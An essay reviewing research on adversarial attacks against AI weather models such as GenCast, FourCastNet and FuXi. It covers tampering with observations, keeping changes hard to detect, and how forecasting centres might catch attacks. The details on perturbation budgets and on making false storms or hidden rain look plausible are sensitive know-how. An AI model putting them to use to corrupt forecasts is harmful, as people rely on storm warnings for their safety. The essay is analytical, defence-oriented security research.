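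The 2025 attack by Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck approximates the gradient by using a few representative noise levels instead of the full sequence. With two levels instead of 20, a five-day forecast takes 20 passes instead of 200. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful, much like the one Athalye and colleagues used against image defences.

### False storms and hidden ones

Many institutions in many countries operate the land stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites that collect weather observations. Imgrund and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with some of these observations and who knows GenCast's parameters. The second assumption is realistic because Google has published the parameters. According to *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025), the parameters of most popular AI weather models are also public.

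Imgrund and colleagues report that changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, about as many as one satellite supplies, could make GenCast forecast extreme events that would not happen or miss real ones. The detection rate for these attacks stayed below 3.1% even under ideal conditions.

Ueyama and colleagues later reran the attack with its original budget, which limits the standard deviation of the change to each variable to 0.07 in normalised units. For a temperature map with a standard deviation of 15 °C, that allows a typical change of about 1 °C. In relative terms, this is a little over half the usual image budget of 8/255. Single points can change by more, because the budget limits the typical change and not the largest.

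This budget limits the size of the change but not the number of points it affects, so the attack can slightly alter a whole map. The 0.1% figure therefore seems to be the share of raw observations an attacker would need to control, not the share of map points that change. Whether controlling that share is enough depends on how raw observations become maps, but Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished maps directly.

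### From a satellite to a map

Forecasting centres build their maps through data assimilation, which combines new observations with the previous short-range forecast and gives more weight to the more reliable sources. If that forecast and a sensor both have a typical error of 1 °C, the best estimate is their average, so a reading that is 2 °C too high raises the mapped temperature by 1 °C. With ten more sensors of the same quality nearby, the false reading has a weight of one twelfth and raises the temperature by only 0.17 °C.

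An attacker who controls one satellite has to work out which false readings would produce the desired map after assimilation. Some maps may be impossible to produce this way, and a reading that differs too much from its neighbours may fail a quality check. But assimilation could also help the attacker by adjusting wind and pressure to fit a false temperature, which may make the finished map look more natural than one the attacker altered directly.

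Existing quality checks are better at finding one faulty station than coordinated small errors across many stations. Careful checks can take hours or days, but forecasts have to go out on time. Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) are exploring whether AI can forecast directly from raw observations. Forecasting this way would remove a step that currently dilutes false readings.

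The need to keep false readings consistent over time should hinder attackers less here than with electricity demand forecasters. GenCast takes only two sets of maps as input, so each set appears in two successive inputs instead of 96. However, a false map also affects the short-range forecast that the next assimilation starts from, and no experiment here includes that feedback.

### Changing only the temperature

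Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet with a method called WAAPO, which searches for a change to the starting maps that brings the forecast close to a chosen target. An attacker can restrict the change to certain variables or to one region, and the search penalises extreme values and abrupt steps between neighbouring points. Without the penalty on abrupt steps, a visible patch appeared on the map.

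In a test by Arif and colleagues, the model forecast the weather 24 hours ahead, and the attacker tried to make that forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. When the attack could change every variable, the temperature forecast came closer to the false target than to the truth. Changing only the surface temperature worked about as well. When the attack could change only the temperature over South America, the forecast changed there but didn't resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes neighbouring regions and so dilutes a local change. They show these results as maps without giving forecast errors.

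They also argue that the changes are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in normalised units at every point of all 20 maps. The total size of the temperature-only change, measured by Euclidean length, is 0.565 times that of the noise, and the size of the South American change is 0.105 times. But these attacks alter far fewer values than the noise does. Per altered value, the typical changes are

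$$0.565\times0.3\times\sqrt{20}\approx0.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.105\times0.3\times\sqrt{346}\approx0.59$$

because the first attack alters one map in 20 and the second one value in 346. The first is about two and a half times as large as the noise, and the second about twice as large.

If one unit is about 20 °C, roughly the standard deviation of surface temperature across the globe and the seasons, the attack changed temperatures by about 15 °C worldwide or 12 °C over South America. Anyone with a thermometer could notice a change that large. In most places, the temperature at a given time of day differs by only a few degrees between tomorrow and four days later, so a much smaller change could have fooled a forecaster that simply repeats the latest map. The search doesn't penalise the size of the change itself, so a smaller one might have worked on FourCastNet too.

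Another weakness of the comparison with noise is that the evidence that FourCastNet tolerates noise comes from the average of many forecasts, each with different random noise. Averaging partly cancels the effects of the noise, even if each forecast changes a good deal. A fair test would compare one attacked forecast with single forecasts from noisy maps.

Arif and colleagues count it as a success that their attack left wind and pressure unchanged, but I think this could help a defender detect it. Temperature, pressure and wind depend on one another, so a large change to temperature alone produces a state that the real atmosphere would rarely be in. The attack on household power had the same weakness when it altered voltage and current separately.

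Deng and colleagues try to avoid such traces. They first tested existing attacks on a smaller model that forecasts daily rain and temperature at 1,320 points across North America. The targeted attack from the wind power study produced a false forecast of rain in Iowa but also left visible changes in the input far from Iowa. Their method, FABLE, splits the input into averages of neighbouring values and differences between them. If two neighbouring cells have 10 and 12 mm of rain, changing both to 11 mm alters the difference but not the average. FABLE puts the larger changes into the differences, where they look like the natural patchiness of rain. Deng and colleagues report that FABLE reaches its targets about as well as existing methods and keeps the input closer to the original.

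They criticise Imgrund and colleagues for confining changes to patches, which can create visible edges. That criticism fits the South American test better than the rerun by Ueyama and colleagues, in which the attack on GenCast spread its changes widely.

### Taking the rain out of a forecast

Ueyama and colleagues wanted to know which small changes to the real atmosphere might prevent extreme rain. Attacks that only exploit a flaw in GenCast don't help with this, so the researchers had to distinguish them from plausible changes in the weather. For each of the 219 extreme rain events in 2022 that passed a fixed threshold, they tried to reduce GenCast's rain forecast in a small region around the event by altering only temperature and wind 12 hours before the rain.

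They compared the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, which adjusts the maps directly, with their own method, which nudges GenCast's noise removal towards less rain while it produces the maps. Maps made this second way should stay closer to weather that is likely according to GenCast. The table gives averages over all events. The last column is the change in forecast rain outside the target region, assuming the published figures are in metres, the usual unit for this dataset.

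| Method | Less rain in target region | Extreme points brought below threshold | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct attack | 94.9% | 100% | 0.435 mm |
| Guided, weakest setting | 31.4% | 78.2% | 0.003 mm |
| Guided, medium setting | 72.0% | 99.7% | 0.008 mm |
| Guided, strongest setting | 84.8% | 100% | 0.010 mm |

The direct attack removed the most rain, but it changed the forecast outside the target region more than 40 times as much as the strongest guided change did. Global rainfall averages about 1.4 mm in 12 hours, so a change of 0.435 mm is nearly a third of the average. In the examples from India and Mozambique, the direct attack removed almost all the rain from the target region without increasing it nearby. The guided changes moved some of the rain into neighbouring regions, which is more plausible because the moisture has to go somewhere.

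Much of the globe is also too far away to affect the target location's weather within 12 hours. Even a wind of 50 metres per second carries air only about 2,200 km in that time. The attack therefore either wasted much of its budget on distant places or exploited responses in GenCast that the atmosphere doesn't have. Limiting the changes to within about 2,000 km of the target would help show which.

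Ueyama and colleagues then applied three tests of plausibility:

- **Height:** The direct attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although this kind of rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. The guided method concentrated its changes there.
- **Internal signals:** They compared the signals inside GenCast with those for real weather. The direct attack moved the signals much further away, both inside and outside the target region.
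- **Transfer:** They gave the altered maps to GraphCast, a weather model with a different design. The direct attack reduced the rain in the examples from India and Brazil but not enough in the one from Japan. The guided changes worked in India and Brazil and partly in Japan.

The height test seems to me the most convincing, because it relies on meteorology instead of another network. The second test favours the guided method, since GenCast is used both to help produce the changes and to assess them. Transfer is weak evidence of plausibility, because adversarial images also transfer between networks that share the same flaws, and weather models may share flaws because they learn from similar records of past weather. The guided changes were also smaller at every setting, which could explain part of their advantage. The direct attack is the only baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much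 rain random changes of the same size would have removed.

### How much is the atmosphere's own sensitivity?

Meteorologists were looking for worst-case changes to forecasts before anyone had found an adversarial image. ECMWF uses singular vectors, the small changes that grow fastest under a linear approximation, to create the varied starting maps for its ensemble forecasts. In 2003 Mu Mu and colleagues proposed a version without the linear approximation, which looks for the starting change $x_0$ that solves

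$$\max_{x_0}\;\big\|M_t(X_0+x_0)-M_t(X_0)\big\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_0\|\le\delta$$

where $M_t$ is the forecast model, $X_0$ the original map and $\delta$ the budget. This is an untargeted attack that uses the clean forecast as its reference. Its inventors wanted to know which errors in the starting map would do the most harm, so that they could take extra measurements there.

In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for FuXi, an AI weather model, and then made the same change to the starting map of WRF, a physics-based model. If the change only exploited a flaw in FuXi, it should have had little effect in WRF. They studied five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones in the north-west Pacific between 2020 and 2023, none of which were in FuXi's training data.

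The change to the starting map was limited to an average energy of 0.4 m²/s², about the size of the usual errors in such a map. This is equivalent to a typical change of 0.9 metres per second if only the wind is altered, or less than half a degree if only the temperature is. Both models had originally forecast Typhoon Chanthu's track to within 100 km, but the change moved the storm's forecast position after five days by more than 1,400 km in each.

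Across the 12 cyclones, these changes consistently altered the forecast weather around the storm more than random changes of the same size, in both FuXi and WRF. They also had more effect than changes made from FuXi's own recent forecast errors. The effect on Chanthu was only slightly smaller in WRF than in FuXi, even though Pu and colleagues had optimised the change for FuXi. A search in WRF might have found a change with a larger effect. So a large part of FuXi's sensitivity here appears to come from the atmosphere, or at least from something FuXi shares with the physics-based model.

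The gap between the optimised and random changes is probably exaggerated, though, because the random changes were independent from point to point, and such fine-grained noise tends to die out quickly in a weather model. The recent forecast errors are a more natural comparison, but Pu and colleagues didn't scale them to the same size.

The result also can't be extended to every attack, because Pu and colleagues removed structures smaller than about 200 km while searching for the change. Flaws in a network may well be most common at those small scales. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, energy at the smallest scales rises during GenCast's forecasts when it should fall. FABLE is designed to put its larger changes into differences between neighbouring points about 100 km apart, so this experiment is weak evidence of how FABLE's changes would behave in a physics-based model.

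AI models are less sensitive to small random changes than physics-based models are. In physics-based models, very small errors grow fastest, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect, and it means that better measurements bring smaller and smaller gains. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI models mostly lack this effect. In two physics-based models, the smallest random errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, they grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. Larger random errors grew similarly in both kinds of model.

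Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small and fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

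AI weather models react less than physics-based ones to tiny random changes, and about as much to larger ones. They may still be vulnerable to changes chosen by an attacker, since image classifiers also tolerate random noise well but can be fooled by small chosen changes. An attack on an AI model can therefore look especially impressive next to tiny random noise, partly because the noise has so little effect. Attacking all four versions of Pangu-Weather with the same limit on the size of the changes would show whether the versions that tolerate random errors better also resist attacks better.

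### What a forecasting centre could check

No one seems to have tested the changes by Imgrund and colleagues in a physics-based model, which would be the most direct way to find out how much of their effect is due to GenCast itself. Ueyama and colleagues propose this test as the next step for their own changes but warn that it is difficult. A physics-based model needs a starting map in which wind, pressure and temperature fit together. A change that breaks this balance may fade quickly, even if a similar but balanced change would have grown.

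That fading could help a defender detect an attack. A centre that runs both kinds of model could start them from the same map and compare the results. A hurricane that appears only in the AI forecast would be suspicious. Smaller changes would be harder to catch, because the two forecasts often differ anyway. In the 12 cyclones that Pu and colleagues studied, the average error in the storm's position after five days was 272 km for FuXi and 364 km for WRF, so an attack that moved a storm by 200 km might look like an ordinary difference between forecasts. The comparison would also have missed the change that moved Typhoon Chanthu by 1,400 km, because it affected both models' forecasts in the same way. Forecasting centres do not appear to have responded publicly to these attacks.
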